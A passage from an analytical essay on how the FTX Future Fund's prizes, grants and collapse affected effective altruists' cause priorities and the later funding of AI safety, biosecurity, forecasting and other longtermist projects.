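Some applicants misunderstood what the Fund wanted. The team had asked for projects that could grow massively, meaning ones that would start small and expand if they worked, but it got requests for tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars up front. The advertising also had clear limits, since it drew few good proposals on space governance and few founders from outside the community.

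The Fund's staff wanted to change how effective altruists spent their time. They thought it was healthier for people to ask what they could make happen themselves than to debate what the movement should do in the abstract. One regrantor reported becoming "much less complacent", and another had been nudging people to change careers. The Fund chose which comments to publish, and those comments are more about ambition than any particular cause. But a community that spends less time debating what it should do will probably spend less time comparing causes.

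### The Project Ideas Competition

When it launched, the Future Fund (2022) offered $5,000 for each new idea it liked enough to add to its project list. Entrants had one week, until 7 March, to submit ideas. They had to follow the format of the existing list, which put each project under one or more areas of interest. The Fund alone chose the winners.

The announcement drew more than 700 comments, over twice as many as any other post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In *Awards for the Future Fund's Project Ideas Competition*, Beckstead (2022) counted close to 1,000 submissions, about double what the team had expected. The team chose six winners, gave another $5,000 to Fin Moorhouse for a separate list of projects, and awarded 15 honorable mentions of $1,000 each. At the advertised rates, the prizes totaled $50,000, or about $50 per submission. The Fund got a lot of attention for little money,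 though many entrants may have cared less about the prize than about seeing a rich funder take up their idea.

Some entrants kept their own concerns and adapted their proposals to the Fund, using its headings to bring in causes it had not listed. One wanted to stop factory farming from spreading to space colonies, and filed the idea under space governance while openly proposing a new area of interest. Rory Fenton put a global campaign against lead poisoning under economic growth and won an honorable mention.

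Three of the six winning ideas were about AI, but that reflects the staff's choices. The staff already knew most of the ideas they liked, which Beckstead found somewhat surprising. The competition mainly reminded them of projects they had forgotten or gave them clearer descriptions of ones they already knew.

The Forum's readers and the Future Fund had different favorites. A commenter on the Fund's announcement found that none of the three publicly posted winners was among the 75 highest-rated comments, although eight of the nine public honorable mentions were. If readers had just been guessing what the donor wanted, their votes should have matched the main awards better. But three winners is a tiny sample, and early comments had more time to collect votes.

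### Students and career changers

The money most clearly changed what some people worked on. By June 2022, regrantors had made more than 30 grants, ranging from $1,450 to $175,000, to develop talent or help people change careers. Andi Peng got $42,600 for salary and computing to research AI alignment, and Braden Leach got $175,000 for his work on biosecurity. A summer program in machine learning safety cost up to $4,900 for each of its 100 places.

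A small grant can have a lasting effect on a student. Someone who spends a summer on AI safety will meet people in the field, learn its methods and perhaps find a first job there. They may later rank AI above other causes partly because they know it best, and a survey taken in the year of the grant wouldn't show this.

It is less clear how many of these people would have done something else without the money. Leach had already written about the Biological Weapons Convention, and a student who signs up for a nine-week AI safety program is probably already interested in the subject. There were also other funders. Linch, commenting for the Long-Term Future Fund, invited people who wanted to build AI safety skills to apply there and said the fund could assess them better than many regrantors. That fund was much smaller than the Future Fund, so it could have replaced only some of the grants.

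### Paying people to disagree

One of the Fund's regrants also provided $100,000 in prizes for essays criticizing the theory or practice of effective altruism, less than 0.1% of what the Fund had committed by June. A separate blog prize, meant to encourage public conversation about effective altruism and longtermism, got $900,000.

The Fund made a much larger offer on 23 September 2022. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) invited people to change the Fund's mind about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they described roughly as AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less. They said their interest in AI depended on difficult judgments that others had not examined closely enough. They thought it really possible that AI was "a misguided sideshow", that they should focus on it even more, or that they were working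 on the wrong parts of the problem. They strongly suspected at least one of these was true, and said finding out could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars.

The contest had three propositions. Their probabilities were Beckstead's own and did not necessarily represent the views of the rest of the team or its funders.

| Proposition | Beckstead's probability | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
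|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity will lose control of it and go extinct or drastically curtail its future potential | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| AGI will arrive by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI will arrive by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | None |

The main prizes were:

- $1.5 million for moving either of the first two probabilities below 3% or above 75%
- $500,000 for moving any of the three to a threshold in the table
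- $200,000 for a new standard reference on one of the questions, or for the standard critique of Beckstead's position
- $50,000 each for the three most informative entries, and $15,000 each for the next three to ten

Beckstead also sketched a probability of AGI arriving in each year, which declined steadily until a year near the end of the century was about half as likely as one near the start. Together with his 60% chance of AGI by 2100, this implies about a 41% chance by 2070. Multiplying that by the 15% chance of catastrophe if AGI is developed by 2070 gives an overall chance of roughly 6%. An entrant who won $500,000 by lowering the 15% to 7% would have reduced the overall chance to about 3%. For a longtermist, a 3% chance of losing most of the future is still enormous. One commenter doubted that even a winning entry would lead the Fund to stop funding AI safety, and that doubt seems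 right.

The $500,000 thresholds rewarded only large changes of mind. Nuño Sempere objected that this encouraged entrants to present only one side of the evidence, and suggested paying in proportion to the size of each shift. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that large shifts are worth disproportionately more to a funder. Suppose a funder splits its budget equally between preparing for early and late AGI. If it becomes 1 percentage point more confident in early AGI, it moves about 1% of its budget, and each dollar it moves does about 1% more good. If it becomes 10 points more confident, it moves about 10% of its budget, and each of those dollars does about 10% more good, so the total gain is roughly 100 times as large. Sempere accepted that large shifts might be worth more but still thought it safer to reward information than persuasion.

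### Who asked the questions and who judged the answers

The staff would judge the contest themselves, and their decisions would be final. They said they were not claiming to be authorities, but that focusing on their own probabilities would help them learn the most. They did not plan to read every entry or explain why they had ignored one, and would rely partly on people they trusted to recommend entries.

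The Fund admitted that entrants could reasonably doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would acknowledge a mistake. It therefore arranged for a second panel, made up of superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting events) to be chosen by the company Good Judgment. If these judges thought the Fund had wrongly denied an entrant one of the biggest prizes, the Fund would pay at least $200,000 to up to one such entrant for each proposition. The judges could also recommend extra prizes at the lower levels.

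This was a serious concession, because an entrant could win a lot of money without persuading the Fund. But the superforecasters would see only a selection of popular or nominated entries, and they had no say over grants. Guy Raveh pointed out that most voters on the relevant forums either shared the Fund's views on AI or were even more worried. David Thorstad asked for some judges who were less worried about AI than a typical effective altruist.

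Other commenters objected to the contest's questions. Michael Dickens noted that nobody could win by arguing that AI was as dangerous as the Fund believed but another cause deserved more money, or that AI safety was much more expensive than the Fund assumed. He thought the argument about expense might be an easier way to change the Fund's priorities, since a tenfold increase in the expected cost of solving the problem would reduce the value of a grant as much as a tenfold fall in the risk. A reader called weeatquince said the contest also excluded arguments against longtermism itself. Beckstead replied that the contest was an experiment, and that the team had started with something it could explain and judge fairly cleanly.

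This is a good practical reason, but it means the contest tested only part of the Fund's case for prioritizing AI. An entry could have corrected Beckstead's beliefs about when AGI would arrive and how dangerous it would be, but the contest had no way to reward someone who persuaded him that malaria should come first.

A commenter named nostalgebraist wondered whether critics could change the Fund's mind. Open Philanthropy had already paid outside experts to review the reports on which Beckstead relied. One report considered whether AI could cause explosive economic growth. Of the three academic economists who reviewed its final version, two thought such growth very unlikely, and one of them put the chance at about zero. Aschenbrenner, who by then was at the Future Fund, had reviewed it more favorably. Karnofsky had nevertheless come away from the process more confident. Before writing another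 critical review, nostalgebraist wanted to know why the earlier ones had made so little difference.

Tom Davidson, who had written two of the reports, said that he had responded to every review and that the reviewers were more positive than nostalgebraist implied. One reviewer had called his work on timing the most serious attempt they had seen. Davidson's replies show that he engaged with his critics, but they don't settle whether he should have changed his mind. An outsider deciding whether to spend three months on an essay could reasonably have been discouraged.

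The contest was due to close on 23 December. After the team resigned in November, Beckstead wrote in a personal capacity that the Fund was very unlikely to pay the prizes. The Fund had not judged the contest, so nobody knows whether an entry would have changed its grants.

### Open Philanthropy's contest

On 21 November, Open Philanthropy announced that it would run its own version of the Future Fund's competition so that people's work would not go to waste. In *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft (2022) said the new contest would have a smaller prize pool and different judges. Open Philanthropy called it the "spiritual successor" to the original.

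Comments on that post offer limited evidence of how prizes affect people's work. An entrant called porby already had a part-time grant for AI safety, but wrote an entry for the original contest in time that would otherwise have gone to other business. porby said the essay would be extremely unlikely to exist without some financial incentive. Another reader, Jotto, planned to finish an essay with or without a prize. So the money led porby to do extra work, but may only have helped direct Jotto's.

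The new contest kept the questions about whether AGI would arrive by 2043 and how dangerous it would be if it arrived by 2070. According to the rules quoted in Manifund's *AI Worldviews*, the winners would be the essays that did most to inform a panel of Open Philanthropy employees. The panelists' own estimates ran from about 10% to 45% on the first question and from about 5% to 50% on the second. They disagreed much more than one would guess from the Fund's single set of numbers, but they all worked for the same funder, and an outside panel could no longer award a prize over their objections.

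The contest attracted 135 entries, as Schukraft (2023) reported in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. Six of them shared $225,000:

| Prize | Winning entries |
|---|---|
| $50,000 each | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years; Quintin Pope argued that evolution gives no evidence for a sudden, dangerous jump in AI's abilities |
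| $37,500 each | David Wheaton put the chance that AI would become deceptive by default below 1%; Zach Freitas-Groff estimated the risk of an AI takeover from comparable kinds of events |
| $25,000 each | Michael Cohen argued that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe from an existential standpoint; Alex Bates examined how uncertainty in the inputs affects forecasts of AI risk |

At least four of the six winning entries argued that AI was further off or less dangerous than many people at Open Philanthropy feared, so the judges were willing to pay for conclusions that made their own work look less urgent. Schukraft cautioned that the judges did not endorse every argument and had liked some entries for stating a conclusion clearly, even when they disagreed with it. He did not report that any judge had changed their estimates.

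Open Philanthropy awarded a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament on existential risk, which it considered the best recent challenge to its views on AI. The tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, began outside Open Philanthropy's contest and without its funding. That December, Open Philanthropy recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's later research. It deserves credit for supporting people who challenged it, but the grants also gave those people a large financial connection to their funder.

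A funder that pays its critics can become better informed, and the money gives them time to work. This does less to support independent judgment in the wider community, because people still have to address the funder's questions in terms its staff find persuasive. A critic who thinks the funder is asking the wrong questions would be better off with another source of income.

### What the surveys found

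Surveys of effective altruists are the best available evidence on beliefs because they include people who never sought a grant. AI was already rising as a priority before the Fund existed. In the 2019 survey, Dullaghan found that it ranked third by average rating, behind global poverty and research on how to prioritize causes.

The next survey after 2020 ran in November and December 2022. Elsey and Moss (2024) reported in *EA Survey* that global poverty and AI risk had the highest average ratings, closely followed by biosecurity. AI's rating had risen steadily from 2019 to 2022, with no obvious jump when the Fund opened. Ratings for biosecurity and nuclear security rose more sharply between 2020 and 2022. Elsey and Moss suggested that Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine might explain this, and that a broader effort to promote existential risks might have contributed. The Fund was part of that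 effort, but it opened more than a year after the 2020 survey, and the two surveys don't show whether the rise began before or after that.

The timing of the 2022 survey is another problem, because Rethink Priorities opened it before FTX failed and kept it open afterward. Some people answered while the Fund was still making grants, and others answered during the scandal. Comparing early and late answers would not fully solve this, because the news may have affected who responded. Even a real change in views within a few weeks might reflect anger at Bankman-Fried more than the loss of his money.

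About 600 people answered a smaller survey on how the movement should divide its resources. It ran from December 2023 to January 2024, about a year after the collapse. The table compares their average answers with Benjamin Todd's estimates of what donors spent in 2019.

| Cause | Donors' spending, 2019 | Respondents' preferred share, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Global health and development | 44% | 29.7% |
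| AI risk | 10% | 23.2% |
| Farmed animals | 13% | 18.7% |
| Biosecurity (2019) or all existential risks except AI (2023–24) | 10% | 16.0% |

Respondents wanted AI to get more than twice the share it had received from donors before the Fund opened. If beliefs simply followed spending, respondents should have favored global health, which had received the most. But Open Philanthropy had spent years promoting concern about AI, and a donor can persuade people that a cause matters before spending more on it than on any other.

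The same survey also suggests that causes affect who joins. Almost a third of respondents thought they probably would not have become involved if the movement had done little work on the causes they then cared about most, while about 57% thought they probably would have.

In the full 2024 survey, AI and global health tied for the top, according to Pedersen and Moss's *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*. About 35% of respondents called AI a top priority, compared with 30% for global health. Only AI and animal welfare had risen since 2022. The Fund had not listed animal welfare, and biosecurity had fallen even though it received a larger share of the Fund's money than AI did.

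This pattern does not match the Fund's spending very well. Support for biosecurity rose and then fell, roughly as expected if funding drove priorities, but something other than funding may explain both the growth and the decline of interest in pandemics. Support for AI safety kept rising after the Fund disappeared, which counts against the idea that it depended on Bankman-Fried's money. However, Open Philanthropy was still funding AI safety, and OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, while the earlier survey was still open. Either could have hidden a decline caused by the loss of the Fund.

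Support for AI as a cause also rose while average agreement that the very long-term future is the most important consideration fell by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. One reader suggested that many people now expected dangerous AI within ten years and didn't need an argument about distant generations to worry about it. Moss replied that people who rated AI highly were still much more likely to hold longtermist views.

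Pedersen and Moss thought funding might also have influenced the ratings. They noted that ratings for most causes peaked in 2020, when the movement's resources were still growing, and suggested that FTX and related events had reduced its funds and activity from 2021 onward. That explanation doesn't fit the dates well, because the Fund committed well over $100 million during 2022. It would better fit a decline after November 2022.

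These surveys all compare different groups of people. The number of respondents fell from about 3,000 in 2022 to about 1,850 in 2024, and those who had left the movement were the least likely to answer. In 2024, highly engaged members gave longtermist causes 38.9% of resources, compared with 29.7% among less engaged members. If highly engaged people went from 55% of respondents to 65%, the average would rise by just under one percentage point without anyone changing their mind. A change in respondents' engagement alone would therefore probably not explain a large shift, but people who left over FTX or the focus on AI may have differed in other ways from those who stayed.

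A rating also doesn't show why someone holds a view or whether they act on it. Rosenfeld's student organizers went where the funding was while still doubting longtermism, so their ratings could have shown no effect of funding even if they had answered every question honestly.

In a comment on Beckstead and colleagues' June update, Parker Whitfill also suggested that a funder could score applications and later compare people who narrowly received a grant with those who narrowly missed one, or make some close decisions at random. Whitfill wanted to measure whether the grants did any good. Researchers could also have asked both groups which causes they worked on and which they thought most important, but the Fund closed before it could try such a comparison.

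## What happened to the priorities after the money vanished

FTX's bankruptcy was a rough natural experiment on the whole community. In a natural experiment, an event changes one thing for reasons unrelated to the outcome researchers are studying, so they can treat it almost as if they had arranged it. FTX failed because of fraud, not because anyone had found a flaw in the case for AI safety or preventing pandemics.

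If money had set the priorities, the causes that relied most on the Fund should have lost the most ground. People still trying to do the same work with less chance of being paid would be evidence against this view. If the priorities came from shared beliefs, people and the remaining donors should have tried to keep the same causes going, so it would count against this explanation if a cause that seemed popular in mid-2022 faded as soon as the grants stopped.

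### Open Philanthropy raises its bar

Open Philanthropy was the only remaining donor that could have replaced most of the money, and it became more selective. Karnofsky announced in Open Philanthropy's *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* that it would pause most new commitments in AI risk, biosecurity and growing the effective altruism community. It would keep its existing promises and still make some urgent grants, and he expected it to spend billions of dollars on these causes over the coming decades. But if the Fund's grantees now needed Open Philanthropy's money too, it would have to turn down a larger share of applicants. He expected no immediate change in its global health work.

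In January 2023, about a month after the pause ended, Open Philanthropy explained how it had set a new standard. Staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants it had made in the previous 18 months, and some grants from FTX-associated funders. They ranked one grant above another if they would choose it when they could make only one of the two. They relied on rough estimates of impact and a good deal of intuition. Sometimes they ranked parts of a grant separately, because the first $1 million for a project may do much more good than the next.

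They then estimated how much they could spend each year if their longtermist money had to last 20 to 50 years. They divided the ranking into tiers and decided to fund everything in the top four, plus the fifth under some conditions, such as when a grant would be quick to investigate. About 40% of the dollars Open Philanthropy had granted would have made the top four tiers, and about 70% would have made the top five. Karnofsky's best single guess was that 55% of those dollars would still qualify.

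So about $45 million of every $100 million it had granted would no longer qualify. He still expected total longtermist spending to hold steady or grow, so at least that much would have to go to other projects, including some that had lost the Fund's support. People who had never taken FTX's money could therefore lose a grant because FTX collapsed.

Open Philanthropy evidently thought some of the Fund's projects were good enough to compete with its own. That fits the view that shared beliefs came first, though these were the beliefs of one funder's staff, whose outlook was much the same as Beckstead's. Karnofsky did not publish the ranking with the new guidance, though people at Lightcone and Rethink Priorities said they would be happy for others to see their tiers. Without the ranking, outsiders could not tell whether the higher bar hurt AI, biosecurity or community building most.

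### Who rescued the stranded grantees

Three funders offered help within weeks, on quite different terms.

| Funder | Offer | Who could apply |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | New grants, judged by its usual standard | Grantees in biosecurity, AI risk and longtermist community building |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Fast grants from enlarged budgets | Charities, or projects that a charity hosted |
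| Nonlinear | Bridge funding of under $10,000 | Any Future Fund grantee, while a small budget lasted |

Open Philanthropy warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction of applicants, although it would consider the value of stability after such a sudden shock. Its staff also contacted the few global health and animal welfare grantees they knew of who might suit its other programs. Future Fund grantees working on space governance or great power relations fell outside the three areas it named.

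Open Philanthropy recorded $753,162 in grants to support individuals' career changes. That is a small sum, but the Fund's 110 regrants of less than $50,000 had totaled only $2 million. Open Philanthropy listed the organizations it rescued on separate pages, so there is no single total to break down by cause.

Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund had started a fast grants program in 2022, with about 20 volunteers who could approve roughly $4 million between them, according to the fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*. After the collapse, Tallinn doubled the volunteers' budgets. A commenter on *SFF is doubling speculation rapid grant budgets* understood this as an advance on the next regular round, so grantees probably got money sooner but not much more of it overall. Nonlinear, a small AI safety organization, drew on money from its staff and other private donors, and soon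 sent applicants to the two larger funders.

The rescue therefore helped most with causes the Fund had shared with Open Philanthropy. Emre Kaplan had predicted that other donors would carry on many of the Fund's projects, and they did try to in AI, biosecurity and community building. Grantees in the Fund's less conventional areas got no comparable offer, only a little bridge money.

### AI safety's money after the Fund

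AI safety soon had far more money than the Fund had ever given it. The movement's donors together gave roughly $42 million to AI risk in 2021, based on Todd's estimate of total giving and AI's 10% share of it. Annual totals are uneven because a single large grant can cover several years. That year, for example, Open Philanthropy granted $11 million to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, in Berkeley, to cover five years.

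Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which tracks the field's donors, is the best guide to the latest years. It was last updated on 1 November. The table combines its figures with earlier estimates. Dashes mark years without a comparable figure.

| Funder | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future Fund (AI safety) | $32M promised by August | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
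| Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving | — | $46M (AI safety) | — | $409M (broader count) | $1B planned (all catastrophic risks) |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (all causes) | $18M | $33M | $41M | $35M | $64M |
| Long-Term Future Fund (all causes) | $5–6M | $5–6M | $5–6M | $1.2M | Closed in August |
| Longview Philanthropy | — | over $10M (all causes) | — | $60M (AI safety) | $200M (earlier target) |

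In 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $30 million to AI safety, and the Long-Term Future Fund gave about $4 million. With Open Philanthropy's $46 million, the total was about $80 million in the first full year without the Future Fund, nearly double the 2021 estimate. The comparison is loose because the two years come from different counts and some of the Long-Term Future Fund's money came from Open Philanthropy.

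Spending on AI safety was still probably lower in 2023 than in 2022. Ville and Jona, who reviewed the movement's funding in 2023, cited a projection that its major donors would spend about 30% less on AI safety that year. They doubted the fall would be so large, partly because the projection seemed to underestimate Open Philanthropy's spending, but agreed that the total had probably dropped.

People kept applying for grants after the Future Fund collapsed. Two new programs, Lightspeed Grants and the Nonlinear Network, received about 600 and 500 applications respectively in 2023 and funded relatively few. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, wrote that July that grantmakers who used to lack good projects now mostly lacked money. Todd's funding overhang had become a shortage in AI safety within about two years. If the Fund's money had been the main reason people cared about AI, fewer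 should have wanted to work on it once grants became hard to get. But the applications don't prove that people stayed interested, because anyone can ask for money and some applicants may have become interested in AI only that year.

Open Philanthropy's spending then grew from $46 million in 2023 to $409 million in 2025, of which $324 million came from its AI fund and $85 million from a fund for catastrophic risks more generally. The 2023 figure used a narrower definition of AI safety, so the true increase was less than ninefold. Even if only half of the 2025 money met that definition, spending would still have more than quadrupled. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving announced a single grant of $160 million to Resolution, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. By Kahn's count, the Future Fund had awarded the same total across all its causes by September 2022.

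Individual organizations grew in the same way. FAR.AI, a research group, received $460,000 from Open Philanthropy in July 2023. In 2025 it secured commitments of more than $30 million from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). That is nearly as much as the Future Fund had promised to the whole field.

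Tallinn's fund did not grow like this. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* found that 86% of the fund's roughly $34 million in grants that year went to AI. That is a little under $30 million, about the same as in 2023. The total was higher in 2026 because Dustin Moskovitz joined as a second donor and gave $29 million of the main round, while Tallinn's own $34 million was close to the usual amount. Most of the growth in AI safety grants through 2025 therefore came from the couple who were already the field's largest donors before FTX existed.

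AI safety clearly did not need the Future Fund to keep going. It lost a donor that had promised it $32 million in six months, and within three years it had several times as much money. This is much weaker evidence about donors in general, because AI safety never had to manage without Moskovitz and Tuna.

### ChatGPT and the fall in technology shares

OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. Millions of people soon had their own reasons to think about powerful AI, and governments began to spend money on its risks. By April 2023 the British government had announced £100 million for a taskforce on the most advanced models. The Fund's disappearance could have done real damage to AI safety that is hard to see because interest and spending rose so soon afterward.

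Growing attention to AI did not immediately bring new donations, however. Longview expected interest in AI safety to bring an extra $20 million to $100 million in 2024, according to Ville and Jona. But a July 2026 version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reported that AI's rising prominence had not yet brought in much money from newly converted donors. If so, ChatGPT affected funding mainly by giving existing donors a reason to spend more, or by drawing their attention to more projects worth funding.

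That may be changing. Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, to give $250 million for AI safety in 2026, although by November it had not published a list of the grants. In September, the German technology investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million, to be spent over three to seven years. The most recent totals are almost useless as evidence about FTX because they include new money like this.

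Technology shares were falling at the same time. Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, reported that its assets had lost almost half their value over 2022. *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* (Berger 2023) explains that the decline had already led Open Philanthropy to cut its planned allocation to GiveWell's charities from $500 million to $350 million. Global health therefore lost expected funding that year too, although few of the Fund's grantees worked on it.

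Open Philanthropy's response to its losses probably helped longtermist causes, which until then had received about 30% of its money. In the autumn of 2022 it decided to reconsider the split, and Karnofsky's new guidance assumed that longtermist causes would get between 30% and 50% of what was available. A donor can sharply raise a cause's share while giving it less. For example, a foundation with $100 might set aside $30 for longtermist work and $70 for everything else, then lose half its wealth. If it divides the remaining $50 equally, longtermist funding falls by 17% to $25, and funding for everything else falls by 64% to $25.

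In April 2023, GiveWell's median forecast was that Open Philanthropy would give it $251 million that year, $102 million in 2024 and $71 million in 2025. Decisions by one donor and its staff would have caused that decline, regardless of what the rest of the effective altruism movement thought about malaria.

These overlapping events limit what a comparison between causes can show. Let *F* be the harm from losing the Future Fund, *S* the harm from falling shares and *B* the benefit of the AI boom. In the simplest case, where each event affects causes equally:

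Change for AI = *B* − *F* − *S*

Change for a cause outside the boom = −*F* − *S*

The difference between AI and space governance is *B*, so comparing them measures only the boom, not the effect of FTX. To find *F*, we would have to compare two cause areas that the boom didn't affect, one of which had relied on the Fund much more than the other.

A reader used the data in *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (Jacco, 2025) to calculate that funding for longtermist causes fell by 13% between 2022 and 2024. Funding fell by 23% for animal welfare, 21% for work on the movement itself and 9% for global health. If the loss of the Fund had been the main cause, longtermist work should have lost a larger share of its funding than animal welfare, which was not on the Fund's list. However, Jacco's dataset left out several donors, and adding some of them later reversed its finding that the movement's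 total funding was declining.

Biosecurity and nuclear security make a better comparison. Biosecurity had received 23% of the Fund's money, while nuclear security had received little beyond part of Longview's grant. Support for biosecurity fell in surveys between 2022 and 2024, as the money view predicts. But support for nuclear security did not rise, and memories of Covid-19 were fading. A general loss of interest in risks other than AI would explain the evidence about as well as the Fund's closure would.

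### Causes that gained less from the AI boom

Economic growth, the Fund's most noticeable departure from the usual longtermist priorities, had a wealthy backer again, but with a different justification. Berger reported that Open Philanthropy had hired Matt Clancy to lead a program on innovation policy, which aimed to speed up scientific progress safely. Open Philanthropy put the program in its global health and wellbeing portfolio, separate from its longtermist work, and later listed a focus area called "Abundance & Growth" there. This separation supports the reader who had told the Fund in 2022 that growth was an unusual choice for longtermists.

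Space governance is a poor test of whether donors set priorities because the Fund had committed less than $1 million to it. None of the large rescue offers mentioned the subject, and it is not a main interest of any funder that Manifund profiles. Space governance may have faded because it lost funding, or it may never have attracted many people.

Forecasting lasted longer. By June 2022 the Fund had given $8 million to epistemic institutions, the area that included forecasting. More than a year after the Fund closed, *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program* (Tereick 2024) announced that forecasting had become one of Open Philanthropy's official focus areas, with two full-time staff. Open Philanthropy's forecasting fund granted $15.9 million in 2025, about twice the Future Fund's total for the whole area. People at Open Philanthropy had evidently come to value the cause for themselves.

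Coefficient Giving did not keep forecasting as a separate cause for long. It had planned to give out $8 million to $10 million through its *Request for Proposals*, which was mostly about AI tools for forecasting and reasoning. On 25 February 2026 it added a notice that it was winding down the forecasting fund and would support fewer of these projects than planned. The fund became inactive on 30 March, though Coefficient Giving said it would keep making important forecasting grants through other funds, such as its AI fund. Marcus, a forum writer who was glad to see the fund close, still expected at least $5 million a year in forecasting grants in 2026 and 2027.

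The Swift Centre, which publishes forecasts by experts, had $2 million from the Future Fund as of July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting*. It still operates, mostly on fees from organizations, including AI companies, that want help with decisions. Open Philanthropy's *Swift Centre Forecasting Workshops* records a later grant of $200,000 to train British policymakers. The centre's executive director has since denied that it received millions in funding, so the Fund may have paid only part of what it had promised. Because the centre had to find clients who valued forecasts for their own purposes, its survival is better evidence of independent demand than that of a project that simply changed donors.

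Manifold, a company that runs prediction markets, received $1 million from a Future Fund regrant, as an investment made through Alameda. It had other investors and kept operating after the Fund closed. On 1 November 2026 it announced a $275,000 grant from donors using Lightcone Commons, a new grantmaking platform whose funders include Tallinn and Moskovitz.

Manifund, Manifold's charitable arm, did more to preserve the Fund's methods. The Fund had approved $500,000 for it around April 2022 so that Manifold users could donate their winnings. *What happened to impact markets*, a history by one of Manifund's founders, says that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the Fund's team, later asked whether the group would organize regranting like the Fund's, and put it in touch with a donor in mid-2023. This led to Manifund's regranting program, which is still running. Manifund moved $7 million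 in the first ten months of 2026. But it describes its work mainly in terms of AI safety, whereas the Fund had used regranting, its favorite method, for everything on its list.

### Talent search and Longview

The Atlas Fellowship is a fairly clean test of what happened to the Fund's interest in finding talented young people. By July 2022 it had received $5 million each from the Future Fund and Open Philanthropy, according to the EA Forum's *Atlas Fellowship* entry. After the collapse, Open Philanthropy gave it another $1.8 million, apparently in December 2022 (Open Philanthropy, *Atlas Fellowship* grant list), and $2 million in April 2023 (Good Ventures, *Atlas Fellowship* page).

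Atlas closed that November anyway. The forum post *barkbellowroar's quick takes* summarizes three reasons from its closing letter: the funding landscape had changed, its programs had achieved less than its staff expected, and some of them thought they could do more good in AI safety. The first reason supports the view that the project needed the boom in donations. The second would have been a good reason to close even if FTX had been honest and solvent. The third shows people moving from a broad search for talent to the fastest-growing cause, although the money in AI safety may have been part of its appeal.

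Money for finding and training people returned, but for fewer causes. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by November 2026, almost all of them that year. The grants averaged about $7,200, so they resemble the small grants that the Fund's regrantors gave to students. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving also handed BlueDot its program for people changing careers. BlueDot pays for work on AI safety and biosecurity, while Atlas let its high school students decide later what to work on.

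Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, did best of the named projects, largely because it could raise money from other donors. The Fund gave it $15 million in 2022, which it was using for nuclear weapons policy and other causes. Ville and Jona put its total giving from its founding in 2018 until 2023 at more than $55 million. In 2025 alone it directed more than $75 million, about four fifths of it ($60 million) to AI safety. It still has a fund for nuclear weapons policy, but it is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund.

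| Project | Future Fund money | Main support since | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | $5M | $3.8M from Open Philanthropy | Closed in November 2023 |
| Swift Centre | $2M | Paying clients; $200,000 from Open Philanthropy | Operating |
| Manifold | $1M investment | Other investors; $275,000 through Lightcone Commons | Operating |
| Manifund | $500,000 to the charity it grew from | New donors, first introduced by Aschenbrenner | Moved $7M in ten months |
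| Longview Philanthropy | $15M | The donors it advises | Much larger, mostly AI |
| Apollo Academic Surveys | $250,000 | Unclear | Unclear |

Apollo Academic Surveys would have been the most informative case because it was one of the few projects the Fund's published list helped create, but it is unclear who paid for it after 2022. The other five are also a biased sample, because larger and better-known organizations were more likely to find new money than a student with a $10,000 grant.

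### Other risks and the people who compared them

Readers of Jacco's figures disagreed about how the rest of the longtermist portfolio had fared. Jacco looked at Open Philanthropy's grants and found that, compared with the previous five years or so, funding had risen for AI and stayed about the same for other catastrophic risks. One reader could not reconcile this with the shrinking of well-known groups. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which plans for the loss of harvests after a nuclear war or a volcanic winter, had shrunk massively. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute had also shrunk.

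Both could be right, because a group that studied several risks at once, or an unfashionable one, could lose support even while biosecurity held steady. Jacco's count of other risks covered biosecurity and related science, where Open Philanthropy had long-standing programs, and left out Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund and other donors. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave 86% of its money to AI and 7% to biosecurity, which left about $2.4 million for everything else. But in 2026 it added themed rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, with $2 million to $4 million for each.

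For causes other than AI, survival usually depended on another large donor having its own reason to fund them. Forecasting and economic growth had such a donor, while broad talent search lost its best-known program. This is good evidence that donors decide which projects exist, but weak evidence that the Fund had changed anyone's ranking of causes, because it had spent so little on most of them and the causes that faded may have been ones few people ranked highly to begin with.

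Some institutions that might have helped the community rank causes independently have also closed. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute shut down in April 2024, but it had stopped hiring before the Fund existed and Bostrom complained of stifling university bureaucracy, so FTX probably did not cause the closure. The Global Priorities Institute, where Thorstad had worked, closed later. According to barkbellowroar, none of the groups the institute suggested as alternatives worked directly on the philosophy of choosing between causes.

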